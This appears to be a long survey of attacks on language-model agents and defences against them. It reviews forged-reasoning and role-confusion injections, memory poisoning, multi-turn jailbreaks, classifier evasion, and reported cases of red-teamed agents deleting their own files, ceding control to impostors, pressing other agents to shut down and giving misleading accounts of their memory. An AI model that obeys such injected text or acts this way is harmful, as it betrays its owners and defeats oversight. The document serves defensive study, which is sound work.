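| How the player describes the action | Average share of wrong rulings |
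|---|---|
| Plainly | 3.63% |
| Playing down the risk | 6.78% |
| Claiming expertise | 9.58% |
| Giving a plausible but irrelevant reason why it will work | 17.05% |

Irrelevant reasons affected GPT-5.4 the most, raising its error rate from 8.33% to 43.14%. It made no errors on the test's harmless actions, which need no roll, so when given an irrelevant reason it waived about half of the rolls that were required. Nearly all the errors across the 22 models likewise favoured the player by waiving a required roll. But DeepSeek-V3.2 was wrong in only 2.47% of all rulings, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 3.11%.

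Chen and colleagues found no consistent advantage for the two reasoning models they tested. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B made more errors overall than the ordinary version (10.88% against 8.58%). It was wrong in 5.56% of cases even when they were plainly worded, while the ordinary version got almost all of those right. But irrelevant reasons affected it less, adding 14 percentage points to its error rate and 22 to the ordinary version's.

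The scores also depend on which model wrote the test cases. Cases by Gemini 3.5 Flash had a 17.0% error rate, compared with 2.1% for cases by GPT-5.4, partly because Gemini's scenarios were harder to judge even in plain wording. The players follow a fixed script, like the user in MT-Consistency.

### How many turns an attack needs

Each of those rulings responded to a single statement, so a story can override a rule without any gradual build-up. Wei and colleagues measured how much build-up matters when an attack does take several turns. They took successful attacks, deleted the earliest user messages and sent the rest in a new conversation, where the model wrote fresh replies. The effective horizon is the smallest number of final messages that recovers the original result,

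$$H_{\text{eff}} = \min\{\,k : \tilde v_k \ge v - \varepsilon\,\},$$

where $v$ is the original attack's score, $\tilde v_k$ is the score when only the last $k$ messages are sent, and $\varepsilon$ is the drop in score that the researchers tolerate.

The horizon averaged 51% of the messages, or about 2.6 out of five, in 111 five-turn attacks on Llama-3.3-70B. It averaged 73% in two-turn attacks by the same method. A two-turn attack can only have a horizon of 50% or 100%, so the final message alone must have been enough in about 54% of them. A filter that read only that message would have had a chance of catching those attacks.

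A lucky replay can make the horizon look shorter than it is, so Wei and colleagues suggest repeating the replays to get firmer estimates. They also point out that replaying an attack is easier than discovering it. The deleted messages may have shown the attacker what to ask next, even if the attack works without them.

Extra turns also give the attacker extra attempts, which can make a longer conversation look more dangerous than it is. If an attack succeeds on a share $p$ of requests in five turns, and the next five turns work like a fresh attempt with the same chance, the total should be

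$$1 - (1-p)^2.$$

For X-Teaming on GPT-5.6 Luna, this predicts a rise from 13.8% to 25.7%, but the actual figure was 22.0%. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, it predicts 71.4%, but the actual figure was 54.7%. X-Teaming's results were below the prediction on all six models, and ActorBreaker's were never more than a percentage point above it. If the conversation itself had been weakening the models' resistance, the later turns should have succeeded more often than they did. The comparison can't rule out such an effect, though, because the requests left after five turns were the harder ones.

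The length of a conversation can still matter when every turn adds evidence for the same conclusion, as with PHISH. But limiting a model's memory may protect it less than *Building Safe GenAI Applications* suggests, because the single-message version of the Semantic Hijacking Method worked as well as the full conversation. An attacker can sometimes put the whole build-up in one message.

### Losing the thread without an attacker

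These results need a baseline from long interactions without jailbreaks. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) provides one for interactive fiction, where a model narrates and a player can do anything. The benchmark has 100 story worlds based on film synopses. Each has initial facts, commitments the narrator must keep and an intended course, all of which software can check. GPT-5.2, the best of six models, kept 42% of its stories free of violations for 20 turns. Contradicted facts accounted for 40 to 68% of failures, depending on the model, and only a few runs achieved everything the story was supposed to within 100 turns.

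A small risk in each turn can produce a result like this. If a story has a constant probability $h$ of breaking in each turn, its chance of surviving 20 turns is $(1-h)^{20}$, which equals 0.42 when $h$ is about 4.2%. At that rate, roughly a fifth of stories would break within five turns. An experimenter who sent five hostile messages on the same task and saw a fifth of the stories break would therefore have no evidence that the hostility had any effect.

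This baseline is imperfect because players may push against the plot without meaning to attack the system. It also doesn't apply directly to jailbreaks, since forgetting that a character has died is a different failure from giving a forbidden answer. For jailbreaks, the natural baseline is how often the model complies with the same final request after a harmless conversation of equal length.

For agents, the goal-switching runs without hostile messages come closest to a baseline. Three of the four models still drifted substantially in these runs, and drifted more after longer detours. When Arike and colleagues asked the agents at the end which goal they were following, those that had drifted almost always described a mixture of the two. In the runs with hostile messages, the same three models sometimes named the rival goal outright.

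## False speakers and false memories

In most of those attacks, the model could identify the speaker. But in its last mistake, the museum assistant mistook a friend's email for a record of its own decision. An attacker who can cause that confusion has little need to wear the model down, because the model trusts the text as much as it trusts the supposed author.

### How a model tells who is speaking

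Role tags are supposed to show a model who wrote what. To test whether they do, Ye and colleagues built role probes, small classifiers that use a model's activations at one token to estimate which role the model assigns to that token.

Training such a probe on ordinary chats would not work, because text inside user tags also sounds like a user, and the probe might learn the sound instead of the tag. The researchers therefore took passages of web text and wrapped each one in all five role tags in turn. The words stayed the same, so the probe could only learn what the tags did to the activations. Given the activations $h_t$ at token $t$, it outputs

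$$P(\text{role} = r \mid h_t)$$

for each role $r$.

They then ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model's private reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct tags and 83% with no tags. When user tags enclosed the whole conversation, it still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. The pattern also held for gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Across the four models, users' messages relabelled as tool output scored 76 to 88% as user text and never more than 20% as tool output. The scores therefore mostly followed style when style and tag conflicted.

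A linear probe detects only the directions it has learned, so it could miss a correct tag that the model stores elsewhere in its activations. The readings matter mainly because they predict what the model does next.

### From confusion to compliance

In the stronger attack that beat the agents guarding a secrets file, the attacker writes text that imitates the model's private reasoning and concludes that the request is allowed, then puts it in a user message or web page. When Ye and colleagues replaced the justification with an absurd one, the attack succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for a plausible one. When they kept the argument but rephrased it so that it no longer sounded like the model, success fell from 61% to 10%. The attack evidently works because the model treats the planted conclusion as its own, without weighing the argument for it.

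Attacks also succeeded more often when the probe scored them higher as reasoning. Over 626 attempts, the success rate was 9% in the lowest-scoring group and 90% in the highest. But the attempts consist of 313 forgeries and a rephrased version of each, and these two sets differ sharply in both score and success rate. Much of the trend may just reflect that difference.

A second test avoids this problem. Ye and colleagues hid one fixed command to leak a file in web pages, using 212 different wrappers, some of which claimed that the command came from the user. Only 24% of the wrappers made that claim, but all of the top 5% by user score did. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% in the lowest-scoring group to 70% in the highest. The relationship also held among wrappers that made the same claim, so the score adds to what a person could learn from the wording.

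On this view, prompt injection works when a model loses track of where text came from. A model can resist a hidden command either because it perceives that the text came from a web page or because it recognises a familiar type of attack. Perceiving the source would also protect against new types of attack, whereas a model has to learn to recognise each type. Ye and colleagues conclude that current models rely on recognising attacks. Their probe results cover four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the conclusion is an extrapolation for the largest commercial systems.

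### Forged records in a live conversation

An attacker can also fake the conversation history. Ye and colleagues mention user messages that imitate earlier assistant replies, so that the model seems to have complied already. In a Crescendo attack, the user has to coax the model through each step, but a faked history already contains those steps.

Models can mistake their own words for another speaker's even when nobody has forged a message. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that read its own earlier messages in a shared chat channel, took them for the work of a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code to compare the two. The six agents in the study had email accounts, chat, command-line access and memory files that they could edit, and twenty researchers tried to break them for two weeks. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude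 Opus 4.6.

In one case, a researcher changed their display name to match an agent's owner's. The agent detected the impersonation in the channel where it already distrusted the researcher, because the account's permanent ID had not changed. In a new private channel, it couldn't see that history and accepted the researcher as its owner. It then deleted its own memory and configuration files on request and gave the researcher administrative control. Storing the owner's permanent ID in the agent's standing instructions would partly fix this, as Shapira and colleagues point out, but only on platforms that have such an ID.

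An agent's account of its own memory can also be wrong. The same agent told a researcher that it had deleted the record of her name. It had removed the name from its files, but the current conversation still contained it. When another researcher exposed the discrepancy, the agent's explanation was accurate but sounded evasive, which gave the first researcher more leverage to demand concessions.

Cruder forgeries failed. An agent rejected fake configuration commands and fake administrator tags in more than 14 variations, and it decoded a disguised message and refused to pass it on. Ye and colleagues would expect this of a model that has learned to recognise well-known attacks. The study shows that these agent failures can happen in a working system, but it gives no success rates. Several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, and the team did not record every failed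 attempt.

### How a planted text becomes a trusted memory

When a forged message comes back from stored memory, it usually carries no sign of who wrote it.

In another case from *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded an agent to write a "constitution" for its chat server with him. The agent saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the document. He later added special days with their own rules of conduct, and the agent followed these rules when someone reminded it to check the constitution. It tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down, and it removed people from the server because their names were on a list of banned members. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked. A check when the agent saved the link would have found nothing wrong, because the harmful text didn't exist yet.

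Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Misattribution Gap*, studied the process more systematically. Three agents prepare a company's reports and share a store of documents, from which the software retrieves the three closest in meaning to each query. Company policy forbids customer or patient identifiers in the reports. The attacker has permission to upload a document and uploads one written like a compliance policy that requires those identifiers. It enters the agents' context in four steps:

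1. The attacker uploads the document, and the filters find nothing harmful in it.
2. The store saves it without recording where it came from, so it has the same standing as 90 genuine documents.
3. In a later session, the software retrieves it because it matches what the agents are looking for.
4. The agents treat it as policy and include the identifiers. The software saves their reports too, so the false rule can spread into documents that the agents wrote themselves.

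The researchers tested 70 such documents, 65 of which had a measurable effect and met their other criteria. In 59 of those 65 cases, the reasoning of the main model, gpt-oss-20b, cited the planted document as its authority. The effect also appeared in four other open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how it is counted. A search for the forbidden field names found them in 19.5% of outputs, while another model, asked whether the identifiers were present in substance, found them in 87.7%. The claim that harm persists is based on the 14 strongest documents, which reached their full effect by the fifth session and kept it through the twentieth.

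### Who gets the blame

According to the abstract of *The Misattribution Gap*, four safety classifiers detected nothing across 510 checkpoints, and an attribution system confidently identified the model as the cause of all 64 documented failures. The body of the paper reports weaker results on both points.

Two of the four classifiers flagged nothing. One of these, AprielGuard, was trained on memory poisoning but flagged none of the 508 items it checked. The other two classifiers flagged 20% and 30% of the final reports, and one of them also flagged 14% of the documents on upload. Ahad and colleagues attribute the evasion to the policy wording. But when they rewrote five of the documents as blunt commands, AprielGuard still caught only one. The wording may therefore matter less than the subject, since a request to include a customer number looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know the company's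 rules.

The researchers caused the 64 failures themselves, then ran three published attribution methods on the logs. One attributed every failure to the model, one attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory, and one returned an ambiguous verdict for every case. The researchers argue that a company would retrain the model after either of the two unhelpful results, leaving the document in place to cause the same failure again.

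They also prove that, under certain assumptions, no audit of the model alone can distinguish a poisoned memory from a misaligned model, because both can produce the same logs. The proof has little bearing on an auditor who also examines the memory. That auditor could tell the two apart by removing the document and running the task again, or usually by reading the agent's reasoning, which named the document in 59 cases.

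Memory poisoning happens outside the laboratory. Ahad and colleagues cite a finding by Microsoft's security team that 31 companies in 14 industries were planting material in AI assistants' memories. The paper later presents these companies as 31 organisations trapped in the cycle of pointless retraining, which the finding as first described doesn't support.

### Persuasion that carries into other tasks

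A planted document works because it is relevant to the agent's task. If persuasion irrelevant to the task also affected later work, it would be much harder to filter, since nothing in it would look like an instruction. Geng and colleagues' experiments gave some evidence of this, because changes in an agent's views carried over into its choice of tools, but those choices were related to the views.

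In *Persuasion Propagation*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuading an agent on one topic affects its work on unrelated tasks. They gave an agent running on gpt-4.1-nano, a small model, an argument against its stated position on a controversial topic and asked it to commit to the new position. The agent then did web research or coding. Control runs began with a neutral conversation of the same length or with none.

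| Web research | No conversation | Neutral conversation | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken (seconds) | 83.1 | 61.5 | 95.9 |
| Searches | 2.51 | 2.47 | 3.13 |
| Websites visited | 2.47 | 2.08 | 2.42 |

The paper's main result is that persuasion made agents spend 56% longer on research and visit 16.3% more websites than a neutral conversation did. But persuaded agents visited about as many sites as agents that had no conversation. The neutral conversation seems to be the unusual condition, and the question is why it made agents do less research. It is also the outlier in coding, where times were 21 seconds after no conversation, 51 after a neutral one and 25 after persuasion.

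The agent also behaved similarly whether or not the argument had changed its position. The argument's effect on its position was itself hard to measure, because gpt-4.1-nano made a lasting change of position in 52% of trials without any persuasive tactic, compared with 63 to 69% with one. The more easily persuaded versions of the agent didn't show reliably larger changes in their later work.

Jeong and colleagues found clearer evidence with a simpler test, in which they stated directly before the task that the agent believed or disbelieved a claim. Agents averaged 3.2 searches after a statement of belief, 4.4 after a statement of disbelief, and 4.3 after a neutral statement. An irrelevant position in the context can therefore make an agent work less thoroughly, at least when it comes immediately before the task. It is still unclear whether a persuasive conversation has the same effect.

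### The same model in different software

The software around the model also affects how far a planted text gets, because it controls what the agent remembers, which tools it can use and how often it retries. *Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), whose team overlaps with that of *The Misattribution Gap*, measured this by running one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in eight agent designs. It tested each design against up to 14 types of attack over many turns. A run counted as broken if its log showed, for example, that the agent had used a forbidden tool, saved a hostile instruction, or obeyed someone without authority.

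| Agent design | Average share of runs broken |
|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 51% |
| CrewAI | 48% |
| BabyAGI | 45% |
| OpenDevin | 42% |
| Deep-Researcher | 39% |
| Open-Researcher | 36% |
| LlamaIndex | 34% |
| LangGraph | 29% |

Designs with more tools, more retries or a weaker separation between planning, memory and tools did worse. Obeying the wrong party, a system-level form of role confusion, accounted for 27% of the breaks, and corrupted goals or memory accounted for another 31%. When Puppala and colleagues stopped two of the agents from saving memories, breaks caused by poisoned documents and manipulated plans fell by up to 35%.

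The exact rates need some caution because some of the paper's figures contradict each other. It gives an average break rate of 54% for attacks that confuse an agent about who is authorised to do what, but classifies seven of the eight designs as breaking in fewer than 30% of such runs. Even if the eighth had broken every time, the average could not have exceeded 39%.

The ranking may not carry over to other models either. *AgentCanary* (2026) compares three other frameworks on eight open-weight models and finds that the choice of framework changes a model's security score by up to 15 points, and that no framework is best for every model. Puppala and colleagues, however, found the same relative differences when they repeated part of their study with a second model. A framework with a low average can also still be vulnerable to a particular attack. Ahad and colleagues poisoned a system built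 on LangGraph, the best performer in the table.

### Defences that keep sources apart

The most direct defence is to train a model to follow the intended ranking of roles, from system instructions down to tool output. This makes the model less likely to obey injected text but does not rule it out. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which moving an instruction from one role to another often left the output unchanged, and one in which a model trained to separate roles had learned to rely on position instead. In their own probe measurements, system prompt text scored as less and less system-like the further it was from the start, and inserting more system tags made no difference.

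They also argue that a model which learns only to be suspicious becomes less useful, because if it can't distinguish a user's upload request from a web page's, it has to distrust both. This loss of usefulness is plausible, but they don't measure it.

A second approach marks untrusted text throughout, instead of only with a tag at the start, so that the model has a constant signal of the text's source. This should reduce usefulness only slightly because the model can still read and use everything. This approach isn't guaranteed to work either. The wrapper experiment gives some reason for hope, since a plain statement about the source changed how the model perceived a command, but an attacker can also make such statements and put them right next to the command.

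A system has stronger guarantees when the model that reads the untrusted text doesn't make the decision. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes the dual-LLM pattern, in which one model can use tools but never receives untrusted data, and a second model reads that data but has no tools. The 2025 design CaMeL builds on this pattern, according to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026).

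Suppose the museum's assistant worked this way and a visitor asked it to check the date in a forwarded email and reserve a ticket. Before either model read the email, the planning model would write a plan to extract the date, check availability and reserve the ticket. The reading model would then return only a date, which the planning model would use without seeing it. A sentence in the email about refunds couldn't add a refund to the plan, even if it sounded like the museum's director.

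*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted text can't determine which actions the agent takes or how the plan branches. This structural guarantee stops attacks that try to make the agent act outside its plan, whether or not the model recognises them. It doesn't cover the values passed along the plan, so the email could still make the agent reserve the wrong day. CaMeL-type designs can add rules about which data may reach which tool, but these are hard to write for an agent that controls a computer by clicking, because a click has no fixed meaning.

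How much usefulness an agent loses under this design depends on its task. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) predicts little loss for an assistant that carries out its user's instructions, since incoming data should rarely determine the assistant's actions. But a user who asks an agent to work through the to-do list in a colleague's email wants the email to determine the agent's actions, and a strict version of the design doesn't allow that.

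A more flexible method lets the agent act but tracks the origin of everything it reads. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents such a system, called FIDES. If each message $i$ has a label $\ell_i$, with 0 for trusted and 1 for untrusted, the simplest rule for the model's answer is

$$\ell_{\text{answer}} = \max(\ell_1, \ell_2, \dots, \ell_n).$$

If an AI system reads one untrusted web page among twenty trusted messages, the software marks its answer as untrusted and can block sensitive actions based on it. This rule catches every case where the page influenced the answer, but it also blocks many actions that the page had nothing to do with. One remedy is to work out which messages affected the answer and regenerate it from those alone. *Language-Based Agent Control* instead reduces unnecessary blocking by letting a subordinate agent use tools freely until it reads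 something untrusted.

### Checking a memory before it is saved or used

These labels help only as long as the software keeps them. In tests by Ahad and colleagues, FIDES blocked 99 of 101 attacks within a session, but it lost the label between sessions in 101 of 110 cases, and the attack then succeeded every time. Their own fix, MP-IFC, saves the label with the document. When the software later retrieves a document from outside, it strips out any instructions about which fields to include. They compared this with several other checks:

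| Check | What it examines | Attacks stopped or traced | Legitimate material wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MemGuard | whether the content looks hostile | about 50% | 8 of 10 documents |
| RAGForensics | the content, after harm has occurred | none | none |
| CCT | whether the harm stops when a document is removed | 21 of 24 | 0 of 14 test cases |
| MP-IFC | where the document came from | 107 of 110 | not measured this way |

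The two checks that read the content did badly because a forged policy looks like a real one. CCT removes documents one at a time and reruns the task, so it can identify the document that caused the harm without evaluating its content. It works only after the harm has happened, and the repeated runs could require a lot of compute in a large store.

MP-IFC adds little overhead, but it removes instructions from genuine outside policies as well as forged ones, so somebody has to vouch for the genuine ones. Its designers also acknowledge gaps in its guarantee. An attacker can reword an instruction so that the pattern-matching misses it. An agent can also summarise the document, and the software then labels the summary as clean and as the company's own work. Two of the models kept including patient identifiers even after the software had removed the instruction, apparently because their own earlier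 reports were full of medical record fields.

Another check flags documents that the software retrieves for unusually varied queries, because the planted policy had to reach all three agents to have its full effect. It separated planted from genuine documents perfectly in the tests. The abstract describes the approach as immune to adaptive attackers, but according to the discussion, several narrower documents, each aimed at one agent, would get past it. A real company store would probably also contain legitimate documents that every agent needs, such as a style guide, and the check could flag those too.

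### A true label on a false story

Even a perfect record of who said what doesn't show whether what they said is true. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* notes that the isolated model that reads untrusted text can still produce output chosen by the attacker. If a visitor's email falsely claims that the museum has changed its opening hours, the software can correctly label the email as a visitor's, and the assistant may still treat the claim as true.

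In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher emailed two agents from his own address, claimed to be their real owner, and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents identified the address as unfamiliar and correctly rejected the story. But they checked it by messaging the owner's chat account, which the researcher had claimed was stolen. An impostor using that account would have given the same reassuring answer. The agents also reassured each other, although both were relying on that account.

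The agents then refused every other form of proof the researcher offered because he controlled it. This was a sensible response to an attacker's story, but an owner who really had lost his accounts would have had no way to convince them. They needed evidence from a source that neither the sender nor a possible thief controlled, such as a contact the owner had named in advance.

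## Filters that read messages and whole conversations

Keeping sources apart works best for an agent with a fixed plan. A chat assistant has no fixed plan, and the attacker is often the user it is supposed to obey, so its developers rely more on filters that examine the text itself. The simplest filters compute one number from one message, and the most elaborate use a second language model to analyze the whole conversation.

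### How surprising the text is

A perplexity filter gives the user's message to a small language model, which computes the probability of each token given the ones before it. For a message of $n$ tokens, the perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right),$$

and the filter blocks the message if this number is above a threshold. Suppose four tokens of an ordinary sentence have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25. Their perplexity is about 4.5. Four tokens of an optimised string might have probabilities of 0.001, 0.0005, 0.002 and 0.001, which gives a perplexity of 1,000. A threshold of 100 easily separates the two.

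An attacker can hide the string in a longer message, because twenty such gibberish tokens among 480 ordinary ones raise the overall perplexity only to about 5.6. The usual remedy is to compute perplexity over short stretches of text and use the highest value, but then a password, a part number or a sentence in a language the small model predicts poorly can also trigger the filter.

No perplexity threshold helps against a fluent story. "The ticket desk has already approved the refund" is an ordinary English sentence and probably has lower perplexity than a hurried message full of typing errors, so a filter strict enough to block the false email would block the hurried message first.

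### Rewording and random damage

Optimised strings depend on their exact tokens, so small changes often break them. A perturbation filter makes several copies of a message, changes random characters in each, runs the model on every copy and follows the majority result. If the changes break the string in 80% of copies, and each copy breaks independently, the attack would still work in more than half of ten copies only 0.6% of the time.

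But models can read a story with a few misspelt words. If 95% of the damaged copies still convey the story, the attacker wins the vote almost every time. The service also has to run the model ten times for every legitimate message, and random changes can ruin a request about code or arithmetic.

Paraphrasing takes less compute. One model rewrites the message before the other reads it, which removes gibberish and can also stop a fluent attack that depends on its style, such as the forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues tested. It doesn't remove false claims, because a good paraphrase preserves them.

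### Classifiers that judge one message

A message classifier is a language model trained to estimate how likely a message is to be harmful. It blocks the message if the estimate passes a threshold. Because it responds to meaning, it can catch a plainly worded harmful request that has normal perplexity. Two examples are Meta's Llama Guard 3 and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3.

In *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026) tested Granite Guardian and Llama Guard with an automated attack called PCAP. An attacking model writes jailbreaks in the voices of invented people and revises them according to how the target, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, responds. Five attacking models wrote 37,527 prompts in total. Granite Guardian let 22% of them through, and Llama Guard let through 43%.

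Most of those prompts had failed against GPT-OSS, so letting one through was not necessarily a serious mistake. But of the 2,090 that had succeeded, Granite Guardian let through 71% and Llama Guard 82%. The classifiers did worst on these successful prompts, although nobody had tuned the attacks to evade them.

Layers of defence can protect less than their separate failure rates suggest. If GPT-OSS and Granite Guardian had failed independently, about 1.2% of the prompts would have got past both, but 3.9% did. A likely reason is that a prompt that hides its purpose well enough to get past the model also gets past the classifier.

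### A good detection score that misled

Morasso and colleagues then used 300 successful prompts to train three small models to refuse such attacks. They tested the models on 400 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a public collection, and on 400 ordinary instructions. Finally, they ran PCAP against the trained models, using three attacking models.

| Model | Harmful test prompts refused, before and after training | Ordinary prompts refused, before and after | Share of goals PCAP reached, before and after |
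|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 8B | 36%, 99% | 2%, 6.5% | 100%, 34–76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27%, 86% | 0.3%, 0.5% | 100%, 97–100% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 26%, nearly 100% | 1.5%, 4.3% | 49–91%, 8–31% |

PCAP reached almost all of its goals against the trained Llama model, even though the model looks well defended on the HarmBench test. The test gave each prompt one attempt, while PCAP could revise its prompts after every refusal. Training did make the attack slower and more expensive. When Granite 3.3 was the attacker, the share of its queries to Llama that succeeded fell from about 18% to 1.6%, but it still reached every goal by sending an average of 140 queries per goal.

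Granite's false positives more than tripled, although the abstract describes the false positives as minimal. Morasso and colleagues suggest that adding harmless examples to the training data would reduce them.

### Requests spread over many turns

A classifier that scores each message separately can also miss a request that arrives in pieces. *Transient Turn Injection* (Rayhan and Jahan, 2026) describes an attack in which a model asks a series of questions in separate interactions, using each answer to write the next question. Each reply passes the filter, but together they reveal something it would have blocked. The paper is inconsistent about whether the attacking model remembers the whole exchange or only the last reply, so its comparisons between models deserve caution. The weakness itself follows from the filter's design, because a filter without memory can't evaluate the replies together.

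One remedy is to keep a running total of suspicion,

$$R_t = \lambda R_{t-1} + s_t,$$

where $s_t$ is the score of the latest message and $\lambda$ determines how quickly old scores fade. Suppose ten messages each score 0.3. None reaches a limit of 0.5 for single messages, but with $\lambda = 0.8$ the total passes 1.0 at the fifth message.

A nurse preparing a lesson on overdoses might pass the limit at the same point as an attacker. The filter also has to carry the total from one session to the next, because an attacker can start a new conversation. Rayhan and Jahan recommend pooling information across a session, but pooling it across an account means keeping records of what people ask, and an attacker may have several accounts.

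### Reading a reply together with its prompt

Anthropic has published the most detailed measurements of conversation filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model used the list to write example prompts and replies. The researchers translated and reworded these examples, disguised them with known jailbreak techniques, and trained two classifiers on the results.

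The input classifier judges the whole prompt. The output classifier reads the reply as the model writes it and estimates after every token how likely the finished reply is to be harmful. It stops the reply at the first token $t$ for which

$$p(\text{harmful} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) > \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold. Users can therefore read the reply as it appears, but the system can't take back anything it has already shown them.

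According to Anthropic's research summary *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. They added 23.7% to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on ordinary traffic. The increase in refusals was not statistically significant, but it amounted to only 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000.

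An earlier prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by 183 people. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. When Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week, four of 339 participants got answers to all eight questions in that test, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The participants had some advantages over real attackers, since they could see at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week.

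Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could exploit the separation between the two classifiers. Some scattered a request through harmless material so that the input classifier missed it. Others had the model disguise its reply so that it looked harmless without the prompt. The researchers therefore built an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply together with the prompt as the model writes it.

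This classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair. To reduce the cost, they put a smaller classifier in front of it, which checks every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones. The cost per exchange is then

$$C = c_{\text{small}} + f\,c_{\text{large}},$$

where $f$ is the share of exchanges passed on. The small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and passed on about 10%, so the total was 43% of the cost of using the large one for everything. The small classifier can afford to be oversensitive because its false alarms lead to another check instead of a refusal. In the final system, a probe that reads the guarded model's activations replaced the small classifier at almost no cost, and passed on 5.5% of traffic.

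| System | Computing cost of the filter, relative to the old pair | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

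A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The counts are therefore numbers of vulnerabilities, not attack success rates, and an attacker who has found one vulnerability can use it repeatedly.

The savings in computing are large and convincing. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run the model. The evidence of greater robustness is weaker because the counts are small. If the old pair and the exchange classifier were equally robust, the exchange classifier would do at least this well by chance about a quarter of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards partway through. They report no universal jailbreak of the final system. Paid participants also found none for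 the version with the small classifier, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version using automated tools and considerable effort.

Anthropic also says that refusals fell by 87%, comparing the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. Within the newer study, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two systems before it. These figures count all refusals on real traffic, including any that were justified, so they are not exactly false positive rates.

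A filter can limit the damage even when an attack gets past it, because disguising the attack can make the model's answers worse. Two of the disguises that Cunningham and colleagues tested lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. The gap between those two scores suggests that an attacker could find a disguise that lowers the score less.

All these tests concerned information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Training a classifier to recognise those subjects doesn't teach it to flag a false refund approval. A museum could add "only staff approve refunds" to the constitution, but the published results don't show how well the method works for rules like that, where the harm depends on whether a claim is true.

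### Checking for contradictions and drift

A filter for consistency itself would compare the reply with a record. In the simplest design, a classifier compares the new reply with each earlier statement and estimates the probability that the two contradict each other. It flags the reply if any estimate is too high. This would catch the museum assistant when it agreed that the museum opens on Mondays.

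But it might miss the invented refund, which agrees with the friend's email, unless it used a protected log of what the assistant really said.

Comparing every statement with every other also produces many false alarms. Twenty replies with two statements each contain 40 statements, which form 780 pairs. If the classifier wrongly finds a contradiction in one pair in a thousand, and its errors are independent, it will flag 54% of honest conversations this long. Comparing the 40 statements only with five fixed commitments, such as the opening hours and the refund rule, takes 200 comparisons and reduces the false alarm rate to 18%.

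Some contradictions are also legitimate corrections, so a flag should make the assistant give its reason instead of blocking the reply.

Drift filters measure distance instead of contradiction. One design converts the assigned task and the latest reply into embeddings and computes

$$d_t = 1 - \cos(e_{\text{task}}, e_{\text{reply},t}),$$

flagging replies that are too far from the task. The comparison has to be with the original task, so that small steps add up. Even then, the filter may look for the wrong thing. Refunds are close in meaning to ticket sales, while a harmless question about where to have lunch is further away.

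Both designs are closer to proposals than to tested defences. The interactive-fiction benchmark described earlier detected contradicted facts automatically, but its designers had written the facts out in advance and used the checks for scoring. Li and colleagues' survival model comes closest to a measured drift filter, but they tested it only retrospectively and with scripted users. Researchers have also used activations to measure distance from the assistant's persona, but a filter that reads only text can't use them.

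### Immune systems on paper

Some researchers want to combine such checks into an "immune system" that detects an attack, contains it and learns from it. Kaczmarek's work-in-progress paper, *WiP*, outlines one called COG-IMMUNE. It would monitor an agent as it runs, gradually restrict its actions as the risk rises, and keep records that show any tampering. The abstract lists sensible metrics, including the time to detect an attack and the time to contain it, and outlines an evaluation, but reports no results.

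Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Native Immune System*, propose a larger design with six layers, from the hardware up to groups of agents that share new defences with one another. It includes a Cognitive Consistency Score,

$$\text{CCS} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}[r_t \models g],$$

which is the share of an agent's $T$ reasoning steps $r_t$ that are consistent with its goal $g$. The formula doesn't specify how to decide whether a step is consistent, and that is the difficult part. An average also hides rare disasters. An agent that takes 19 sensible steps and then emails somebody a password file scores 0.95.

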